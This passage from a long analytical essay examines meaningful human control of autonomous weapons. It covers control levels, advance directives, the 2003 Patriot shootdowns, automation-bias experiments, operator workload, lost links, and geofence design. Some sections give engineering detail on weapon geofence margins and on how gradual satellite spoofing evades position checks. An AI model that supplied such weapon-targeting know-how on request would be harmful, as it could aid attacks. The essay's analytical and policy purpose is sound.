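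The remaining function is moral agency. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that human dignity requires a moral agent, and so a human being, to make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They object that when a machine chooses a target, no moral agent has made that decision.

They don't think one rule could secure these functions for every weapon. They propose "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part sets one of five levels of control. They adapted the levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

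1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement.

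Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions internationally, and each exception would need its own written rule. Level 3 might be enough against targets that people have already located and chosen, or in simple surroundings where a person confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 might be enough for Phalanx and similar guns that defend a crewed ship or an occupied site. Weapons that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm are harder to predict, which is a reason for more human control.

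The search on the plateau is at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control. It fails all three functions of that control because nobody can catch a mistake, the commander may escape blame for a particular strike she couldn't foresee, and no person decides to attack the particular vehicle and its crew. They later allowed an exception where the area and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human operator, but six hours over 400 square kilometres would not qualify.

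The scheme is easier to apply than the tracking condition, because an inspector can check whether a person has to approve each shot. But it is less sensitive to the setting. CAPTOR, the deep-water mine, also operated at level 5, but the fail-safe argument against it is weak because a human supervisor would have had almost no mistakes to catch. The case against such a mine has to rest mainly on the dignity of the submarine's crew, and readers who don't accept that argument will find the rule too strict.

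Accountability is also less of an obstacle than the scheme implies, because others can blame a commander for choosing to launch a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict. This argument is good if she knew of the danger and ignored it, but weaker if she was merely too optimistic, because carelessness often does not amount to a war crime.

### Authorising actions in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, points out that people cannot follow some operations as they happen. A weapon may act too fast for them, a swarm may do too many things at once, and a long patrol may be so dull that their attention drifts. She asks whether a commander could take responsibility beforehand by signing an "advance control directive".

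Devitt's model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients set out what treatment they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide. These directives, which came into use in the 1970s, matter to her because they let a person make a valid decision about life and death before the situation arises.

Most of the work happens before the commander signs, when the commander plans the mission with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They run the mission in simulation at a speed a human can follow, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up long patrols. For the six-hour search, they might skip the empty hours and stop whenever the simulated aircraft detected a vehicle. The commander would see what the aircraft did when a launcher drove into a village, and could change the parameters and run the mission again.

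The directive then describes the weapon, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the missions and limits the commander authorises, and her goals and attitude to risk. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. During the mission the aircraft keeps records for later review, which it would transfer after landing because it has no link.

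A medical directive carries weight only if the patient who signs it understands their options. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who signs a directive for an autonomous capability, but is given only partial information to serve someone else's agenda, has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible. She also suggests that a senior commander should understand the directive for every autonomous capability under their command.

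On Devitt's account, the commander could be responsible for the search despite the missing link, if the planning was thorough and the directive dealt with the difficult cases. She does not endorse any particular use, but claims that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, a directive should record the justification. If the planners cannot find a way to protect a passing bus, recording the failure does not solve the problem, but it makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they had never thought of the danger.

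Devitt reports extensive medical evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations rarely cover what actually happens. She replies that a machine can be limited to a small set of functions and cannot reconsider the agreement. The aircraft would therefore follow its directive more reliably than a hospital does, but the critics fear exactly that it will follow an outdated plan. A doctor or relative at the bedside can also interpret a directive that doesn't fit the situation, and nobody on the plateau can do this for the aircraft.

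The comparison also has a moral weakness. A medical directive is justified by the consent of the patient whose body it concerns, but a commander's directive concerns the bodies of strangers who have not consented. Devitt points out that commanders still risk punishment and moral injury, meaning lasting psychological harm from having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks may make commanders careful, but they don't replace consent, so the justification for the search has to come from the law of war and the ethics of killing in war.

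### Can one judgement cover many attacks?

Several governments hold that people can exercise enough control before an attack begins. In the United Nations transcript, Canada's delegate says the necessary human actions can come before or during an attack. Israel's delegate says people can exercise judgement without continuous supervision through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Other governments want a person to judge each attack in its own circumstances. Bangladesh warned that human involvement should not become "merely remote or procedural".

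The argument for setting limits before an attack is that a commander's approval covers every strike that follows if four premises are true. First, the law requires a human to judge whether an attack's expected effects are lawful. Second, a commander can judge a whole set of possible strikes at once by fixing the target types, area, duration and number of engagements. Third, the weapon will stay within those limits. Fourth, nothing will change within those limits that would have altered her judgement.

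The premise about expected effects has good support. The United Kingdom told the group that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I concerns expected effects and anticipated military advantage, and that armed forces then carry out the judgement through control measures. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than the United Kingdom, agreed that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Whether the commander on the plateau meets that requirement is open to disagreement, because the commander doesn't know the circumstances of any particular strike.

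The commander can judge the strikes as a set more easily if they are similar. A crew can reasonably approve fire at any missile heading for the ship before switching Phalanx to automatic, because they would make the same decision about each one. But the launchers on the plateau have different surroundings. The commander could still approve all the strikes if even the worst possible one would be lawful, for instance because the launchers were about to hit a city. She would then also have to consider whether another feasible method would spare the villagers.

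The premise that the weapon will stay within its limits is an engineering matter, and a navigation error could make it false. The premise about change is the weakest in this case, because in six hours a family may shelter beside a launcher, a crew may surrender, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire. The commander might hear of the ceasefire within minutes and still have no way to call the aircraft back.

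Those who want a human judgement for each attack argue that whether a strike is lawful depends on facts at the time and place, some of which emerge only after launch. They say no existing machine can weigh these facts as the law requires, so a person who knows them has to make the judgement shortly before each strike.

Defenders of prior limits make the strong reply that no attacker ever knows everything. An artillery crew cannot see who walks into the target area while the shell is in the air. Singapore reminded the group that the legal standard is prospective and doesn't demand perfect prediction. Its delegate also objected to an Irish proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. The delegate said a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when missiles arrive within seconds.

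The air-defence example shows that a rule requiring fresh human approval for every shot would be too strict in some cases. But it has little bearing on the commander on the plateau, who isn't defending herself within seconds. A shell typically lands within about a minute on a place that a person chose, whereas her aircraft will choose where and when to strike, up to six hours after anyone last looked.

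Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The commander can argue that nothing will become apparent to her and that jamming makes a link unfeasible. Her critics can reply that she chose a method of attack that would prevent her from finding out. She could have waited for better information, sent a crewed aircraft or approved a twenty-minute search. If one of those options was feasible and would still have achieved her aim, jamming is a weak justification for attacking without a link.

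Part of the disagreement is over what counts as one attack. If the aircraft fires four missiles in six hours, it has made four engagements, but a lawyer might treat the whole mission as one attack based on one judgement. Additional Protocol I limits this by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one objective. It has no equally clear rule for launchers scattered over open country. Anyone who calls for control over "individual attacks" therefore needs to specify whether they mean whole missions or single engagements.

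Military practice gives the critics some support. The British air force's Brimstone missile could originally search for vehicles by itself inside an area set by its user. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance so that a person could pick the target. This suggests that commanders fighting among civilians did not consider setting a search area to be sufficient control. It doesn't prove that the earlier mode was unlawful, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law.

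Setting parameters beforehand can thus be enough under IHL when a fresh look at each target would almost never change the decision. A twenty-minute search of an empty part of the plateau might pass that test if someone had just checked it for civilians. The six-hour search doesn't pass, because the commander can easily imagine strikes she would want to stop.

The objection from moral agency would still apply to the shorter search. A defender can say that the commander did decide, since she accepted that whoever was operating a launcher in that area might die, much as an officer does when ordering an ambush. The critic's best answer is that the soldiers in an ambush can see the people in front of them and refuse to fire. On this view, choosing a category of people to kill is morally different from deciding to kill a particular person. Better sensors or shorter missions would not settle that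 disagreement, though limiting the weapon to unoccupied equipment would avoid much of it.

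## Whether an operator can supervise and stop an attack

Suppose the aircraft over the plateau does have a working radio link. An operator at a ground station watches its video and has a stop button, and the commander's staff describe every strike as supervised. That description is accurate only if the operator receives the right information, has time to judge it, is willing to overrule the machine, and can send a stop command that reaches the weapon before the attack becomes irreversible.

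Any one of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. The camera may show the roof of an ambulance but not the red cross on its doors. The aircraft may fire only four seconds after it marks a vehicle. The operator may not question its choice because he has seen it choose correctly two hundred times. Or he may press the button in time, but a ridge blocks the signal. If each condition holds in nine cases out of ten, and the failures are independent, all four hold in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases, so the operator would fail to stop roughly a third of mistaken attacks. In practice the failures probably cluster, because a sudden raid shortens the time, clutters the screen and brings jamming all at once. An operator who has supervised well for months could therefore have little control during such a raid.

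### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries were used mainly to intercept ballistic missiles. Their crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

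On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew's radar screen had displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot had also sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, found that they had complied with their rules of engagement.

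The crew had much worse information than it appeared. Patriot classified missiles partly by flight profile, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered so many types from around the world that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

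The British inquiry also criticised Patriot training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This suggests that the crew had some time to wait, but their training discouraged them from doing so.

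Hawley gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. If that is right, training is a weaker explanation, because hardly anyone could check much in that time. The British investigators' figure of one minute has better support, because they had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from both sides, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. But the two figures may measure different parts of the sequence.

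Eleven days later, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites a military summary of the events. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

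The summary did not explain why both batteries misclassified a plane as a missile. But if they used the same classification software, their agreement was weak evidence that the target was a missile. The same software fault could have caused both errors, just as one fire can melt both locks on a fuze.

People ordered the launch in both cases, so a rule that only required human approval would have prevented neither.

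### Why trust in the system was misplaced

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. Crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

At that ratio, even a rare error is dangerous. Suppose the software detects every real missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over the campaign, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew told that the software correctly classifies 99.99% of friendly flights would be unlikely to guess this.

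US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew that shot it down, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The finding seems fair to the crew, but the failed transponder doesn't fully explain the error. The Defense Science Board reported that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, so designers had good reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

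Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but crew training did not include this information. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of surrounding air traffic had atrophied.

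The inquiries recommended changes to the machines as well as the training. The British investigators thought the classification criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The commander who reviewed their work wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft, better data links between air-defence systems, and more operator control over each battery, which would require new software, displays and training.

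The Army updated Patriot's software and tried a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could run engagements. But when the Army tested the changes in 2006, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors and the conditions behind them were still far too frequent. The test crews had also been inadequately trained, so the result is weak evidence of how well the new design could work with well-trained crews. Giving operators more control helps only if they can learn to use it, and after tests of a later software version, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still judged that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training.

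People can misidentify targets too, so it doesn't follow that they should simply take over. The Defense Science Board also describes an incident in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

### Experiments on automation bias

After an accident, investigators can rarely tell whether the same people would have made the same mistake without the machine's advice. Experimenters can test this by varying the advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants practised telling friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing shape. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers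 randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI switched most often, at an estimated 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Harder pictures raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. Telling participants that the AI had been tested extensively, rather than that it was still being tested, raised it by about 1.7 points.

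These figures measure reliance, not error, because a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. Participants also got barely more than half of the practice rounds right, about what they would have got by guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence about trained crews.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who took part in a repeat of the experiment in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier study who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

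For supervision, how often people accept wrong advice from the machine matters more. The researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. They estimated that cadets switched from a different answer to the AI's wrong one 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%), and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0–21.3%).

The researchers also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. They call this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of a machine's output. But the cadets' figure may be misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice would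 produce about 524 trials in total, close to the 516 reported. If agreeing rounds were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as averse to the algorithm.

It isn't clear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military education. They had volunteered for the study, knew more about AI and got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more common. The adjustment for practice scores and AI background helps, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of other differences in who attends West Point.

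Both experiments may also underestimate the problem in a real control room. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw the machine's label first. Participants also had not spent weeks watching the AI get everything right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A weapon that is nearly always right may therefore be harder to supervise than a mediocre one. Because participants never had to act without a prompt, the experiments could not test whether they would notice something the machine had missed.

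Operators can also make mistakes by being too sceptical of the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output. Operators need to be able to tell which of the machine's outputs to doubt, which depends largely on what they can see.

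### What the screen should show

An operator far from the weapon perceives it only through an interface, the hardware and software that display information and pass on commands. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) writes that interfaces support control by letting the operator monitor the weapon's behaviour and deactivate or override it. Both functions require a usable interface and an operator adequately trained to use it.

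The Tornado case shows why an operator monitoring a weapon needs information about both its surroundings and its own state. A symbol for an anti-radiation missile shows the software's conclusion without the evidence. A better screen could have shown the object's height, speed and descent beside the profile it matched, and the next most likely match. It could also have warned the crew that an identification code was missing, so that they gave less weight to the lack of a reply.

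Just Security likewise warns against interfaces that hide uncertainty or limit override functions. If the aircraft over the plateau rates a vehicle as 55% likely to be a launcher and 45% likely to be a fuel tanker, a red box marked only "launcher" hides the operator's best reason to stop the attack, which is the 45% chance that the vehicle is a tanker.

Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective features get users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. For example, the screen could show the image without a label and reveal the software's classification only after the operator has said what he sees. This takes time, so it would suit a slow search better than defence against a missile.

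Designers can also add a dashboard that explains the software's reasoning, perhaps by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the classification. Puscas considers such efforts important but warns that they add complexity, which can weaken human control. Kahn and colleagues report that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or demand too much thought, especially among people who know little about AI. If the software mistakes a drainpipe for a gun barrel, the highlighted image may still look convincing, and the operator would probably learn more from a second camera angle.

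The override control for stopping an attack should be in the same place in every mode and require only one action. The screen should confirm that the weapon has received the command, because otherwise the operator can't tell whether it got through.

### How many weapons can one person supervise?

A good display still takes time to read. The load on an operator who reviews proposed attacks is the fraction of his time that the reviews would take:

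load = weapons × requests per minute × minutes per review

Suppose one operator supervises twenty aircraft. Each aircraft sends a request every ten minutes, and each request takes 45 seconds to review. Two requests arrive per minute, but the operator can review only 1.33. After an hour, 40 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour for review.

If the aircraft wait for the operator's approval before firing, many of the targets will have driven away before he gives it. If they attack unless he objects, at least a third of the attacks will go ahead without any review.

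With ten aircraft the load is 0.75, and he can keep up on average. But requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly 45 seconds, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = (load × review time) ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

For ten aircraft, this is (0.75 × 45) ÷ 0.5, or about 68 seconds. Including the review, the average decision takes nearly two minutes, which would have been too slow for the Tornado. With six aircraft, the load is 0.45 and the average wait falls to about 18 seconds. But if a convoy drives past and five aircraft send requests at once, the last request still waits three minutes.

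A commander can also reduce the load by expecting faster reviews. At 25 seconds per review, the load from twenty aircraft falls from 1.5 to 0.83 without extra staff, but the operator has little more than half as much time to notice, for example, a school bus.

Armed forces have strong reasons to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and process targets, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than two thousand. Much of the saving may be in routine work whose loss does no harm, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

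An operator's attention also drifts when the workload is very low, as on long, dull patrols. The calculation gives an upper limit on how many weapons he can supervise, but it doesn't show that he will supervise a smaller number well.

### Stopping in time

An operator can stop an attack only if the command takes effect before the weapon hits. Suppose a loitering munition begins its dive 1,000 metres from a vehicle at 50 metres per second, so it will hit in 20 seconds. The video reaches the operator one second late. He takes four seconds to notice a child beside the vehicle and eight to decide to stop the attack. The command takes one second to arrive, and the munition needs three to turn away. The total is 17 seconds, so the munition has turned away three seconds before it would have hit. At 100 metres per second, it would hit after ten seconds, before the operator had decided.

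Organisations also add delays. On 21 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship launched two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. One destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other passed within one or two plane lengths of its target.

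This incident shows how slowly a stop order can come, although it was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, since the ship's captain had decided to fire. At 11:25, a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and soon afterwards someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports the investigation's finding that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then the order could not have affected either shot.

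The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes the Navy's finding that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the decision to fire. This is a reason to give several people the power to stop an attack. But each may wait for someone else to act, so their orders should also specify who must act on a warning and how quickly.

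### Jamming and lost links

A stop command is useless if the weapon can't receive it. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the operator and the weapon use, until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Hills, distance and broken antennas can have the same effect. Sometimes the link fails in only one direction, so the operator may lose the video while the weapon still receives commands, or may still see the video after the weapon has stopped receiving them.

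When the link fails, the operator can no longer supervise the weapon. The weapon then takes its fallback action, which is what it does when it reaches a limit or fails a check. The aircraft over the plateau might continue its attacks, circle without firing until the link returns, fly home, or disable itself.

Engineers also have to define when the link counts as lost. For example, the ground station might send a short signal every second, and the aircraft might begin its fallback action after five missed signals. A shorter limit would make the aircraft abandon missions because of brief interference, while a longer one would extend the time it can fire when nobody can stop it.

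There is a strong military argument for letting the aircraft continue its attack when it loses its link, because if it always holds fire, an enemy can protect every launcher on the plateau with a cheap jammer. But the commander's staff expect jamming, so if she sets the aircraft to continue, she is knowingly approving an unsupervised attack. She should choose that setting only if she would have been justified in launching the aircraft without a link. She might be justified over an empty firing range, but near the two villages the objections to the original six-hour search still apply.

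Designers can make a weapon hold fire unless the operator keeps renewing his permission, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a handle. If the operator's signal fails to arrive, the weapon then holds fire, whereas with a stop button the attack would go ahead. As a result, jamming will prevent some lawful attacks. Renewed permission also does nothing about automation bias, because an operator can renew it without looking.

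### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made this choice urgent. Both sides fly small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video, and the picture often breaks up near the target, where jammers are close and the ground blocks the signal as the drone descends. One remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a terminal guidance module called the TFL-1.

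A drone that works this way is closer to a guided missile. It is not operating as an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has chosen the particular vehicle. But once the link fails, the pilot can't stop the attack if the crew surrender, or if the software switches from tracking a lorry to tracking the ambulance beside it. At 30 metres per second, a drone covers the last 300 metres in ten seconds. That is a much shorter gap in supervision than six hours over a plateau, but it comes when the pilot would have had the closest view.

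Software that searches for a new target after losing the link would reduce human control much further, because no person would have chosen the object it hits. In 2023 the makers of another Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, told journalists that it had carried out some attacks without a human operator. Outsiders have had little way to check the claim. Companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate what their software can do, and armed forces have reasons to keep quiet about how they use it.

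For most strikes, the public does not know whether a pilot marked the target, approved the software's suggestion or had no part in the choice. There is also no reliable public count of how often the link fails before impact, or how often the software then hits the wrong object. Videos of strikes do not settle these questions, because a box around a vehicle looks the same whether a person or a program put it there. Investigators would need the drone's records of who marked the target and when the link failed, but the impact often destroys any copy on board.

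## Limits on where the weapon may attack

An area limit can keep working when the radio link fails, because the commander sets it before launch and the weapon stores it on board. For the search of the plateau, the commander might write "20 by 20 kilometres" in the mission plan. That could describe where the aircraft may fly, where it may search for launchers, where it may attack them, or where its explosions may do harm. These four areas are rarely the same, and a weapon can stay within one while breaching another.

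### Four kinds of area

The flight area has to include the route to and from the airfield and enough space to turn. On its way to the plateau, the aircraft may cross 60 kilometres of friendly territory, where it should not fire at anything.

The search area is where the software compares objects with the target profile. A camera at altitude can see several kilometres past the edge of the flight area, so the commander could let the aircraft track a launcher as it approaches the plateau but forbid an attack until it arrives.

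The attack area is where a target must be when the weapon strikes it. On the plateau, it would exclude the two villages. The software has to check the target's position as well as the aircraft's, because an aircraft whose missiles fly eight kilometres can stay inside its flight area and destroy a vehicle eight kilometres outside it. A loitering munition such as Harpy flies into its target, so a boundary on its movement also limits where it can attack.

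The effects area is where blast, fragments and debris may do harm. If a missile's fragments are dangerous up to 150 metres away, a strike on a launcher 100 metres outside a village can kill people in the village. The attack boundary therefore has to be set back from the houses by at least 50 + 10 + 150 = 210 metres if the aircraft can locate a target to within 50 metres and the missile lands within 10 metres of its aim point.

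Camilla Cooper, who teaches operational law at the Norwegian Defence University College, proposes an effects area that moves with the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022), she argues that engineers should program a weapon to cancel its attack if unidentified people appear within this area. Armed forces already measure the distance from a target to the nearest protected person or object, and the shorter it is, the more senior the officer who must approve the strike. Unlike a fixed boundary, her proposal requires sensors that can detect people.

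Official texts do not separate the four areas. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing and training to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If the enemy has jammed its link to the operator, it can only terminate the engagement.

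The clause sets no maximum area, so a commander who intended the weapon to search a whole province could comply with it. The clause may also be out of date, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which made the update due in early September.

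In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, paragraph III.7B lists ways to control a weapon's effects, including limits on target types, duration, "geographical scope" and the number of engagements. Paragraph III.7E would have states limit "the operation of LAWS to a defined perimeter" and restrict the weapons' use to military objects. "Operation" could mean flying, searching or attacking, and an explosion just inside the perimeter can still harm people outside it. Paragraph III.7B partly addresses this because it covers effects. Both paragraphs say only what states "should" do, but paragraph III.2 prohibits any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires.

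### How a geofence works

A geofence is usually a list of coordinates for the corners of a polygon, sometimes with a minimum and maximum height. The commander's staff draw it on a map and load it into the weapon before launch. One mission may need several, such as a large polygon that the aircraft must stay inside and two small ones, around the villages, where it must not attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, similarly suggests programming in a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be.

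Software can detect whether the coordinate file changed on its way to the aircraft by comparing a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. But it may not detect that an officer typed 34 instead of 43, because the result is still a valid polygon. Maps also use different reference models of the Earth, and mixing two can shift every corner of the polygon by a hundred metres or more. A second person should therefore read the coordinates back from the weapon and plot them on a map before launch.

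In flight, the weapon estimates its position several times a second and tests whether that point is inside the polygon. One common method is to draw a line outwards from the point and count how often it crosses the boundary. If the number is odd, the point is inside. The software also calculates the distance to the nearest edge so that the weapon can react before it crosses the boundary.

To enforce the boundary, the autopilot can turn the aircraft back, and the firing circuit can stay disconnected unless the target's coordinates are inside the attack area. If the aircraft crosses the line anyway, a fail-safe can make it stop, return to a set place or destroy itself. Designers can run these checks in a separate runtime monitor so that a fault in the targeting software does not also disable the geofence.

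Some area limits do not depend on coordinates. For example, a gun bolted to a tower cannot hit anything beyond its range. Fuel is a much weaker limit for a weapon that has to search for a long time. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes an imaginary anti-tank munition called Alpha-100, which can search 20 square kilometres for up to two hours and has a top speed of 300 kilometres per hour. A circle of that area is only about five kilometres across, but even at half its top speed the munition would fly 300 kilometres in two hours. Its fuel would therefore take it far outside its area if the geofence failed.

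### The safety margin

An aircraft flying straight at the boundary has to begin its turn well before it gets there. The minimum distance is:

margin = speed × reaction time + turning radius + position error

The turning radius appears because an aircraft in a level turn keeps getting closer to the line until it is flying parallel to it. By then it has moved towards the line by one radius, which is:

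radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 50 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, whose tangent is 1, the turn radius is 2,500 ÷ 9.81, or about 255 metres. With one second of delay and 30 metres of position error, the aircraft must start its turn 335 metres before the line (50 + 255 + 30).

Speed affects the margin most because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. At 100 metres per second, the margin is about 1,150 metres. At the original speed, a gentler bank of 30 degrees would raise the margin to about 520 metres. The formula also leaves out wind, and a tailwind of 15 metres per second would carry the aircraft roughly 150 metres further.

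A fast weapon is therefore hard to confine to a small area. If Alpha-100's 20 square kilometres formed a square, and the munition flew at its top speed with the same delay, bank and error, it would need a margin of about 820 metres and would have to start turning whenever it left the middle eight square kilometres. It could slow down, or use its sensors to search the outer part without flying over it, but a designer who wants tight boundaries should prefer a slow weapon or one that can hover.

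### False signals and lost signals

An enemy can make the weapon's position error larger than the assumed 30 metres. Signals from navigation satellites are very faint when they reach the weapon, so they are easy to jam. An enemy can also spoof them by transmitting counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position.

Spoofing is the greater danger to a geofence. If false signals make the aircraft calculate its position as two kilometres north of where it really is, it can fly almost two kilometres beyond the southern boundary and still pass every check. A fail-safe that uses the same false position will not work either.

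Software can reject a sudden jump of two kilometres in the reported position, because an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second cannot move that far in a second. But a spoofer might avoid this check by shifting the position by only one metre per second. After ten minutes the error would be 600 metres, much more than the margin. Encrypted military signals make spoofing harder, as do antennas that detect where a signal comes from. A second receiver of the same type helps little because it may accept the same false signal.

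Jamming is easier to detect, since the receiver stops producing a reliable position. The weapon can then continue on inertial navigation, which uses motion sensors to estimate how far it has moved from its last known position. Small errors in these sensors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error a, the position error after t seconds is roughly ½at². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, would affect the margin at 50 metres per second as follows:

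| Time without satellite signals | Added position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 335 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 353 m |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 785 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 2,135 m |

The centre of a 20-square-kilometre square is about 2,240 metres from each side, so after ten minutes the aircraft has almost nowhere in the area to fly safely. Better sensors drift much more slowly. The aircraft can also correct its estimated position by matching camera images of the ground with stored images, although this works badly over water or snow and in fog.

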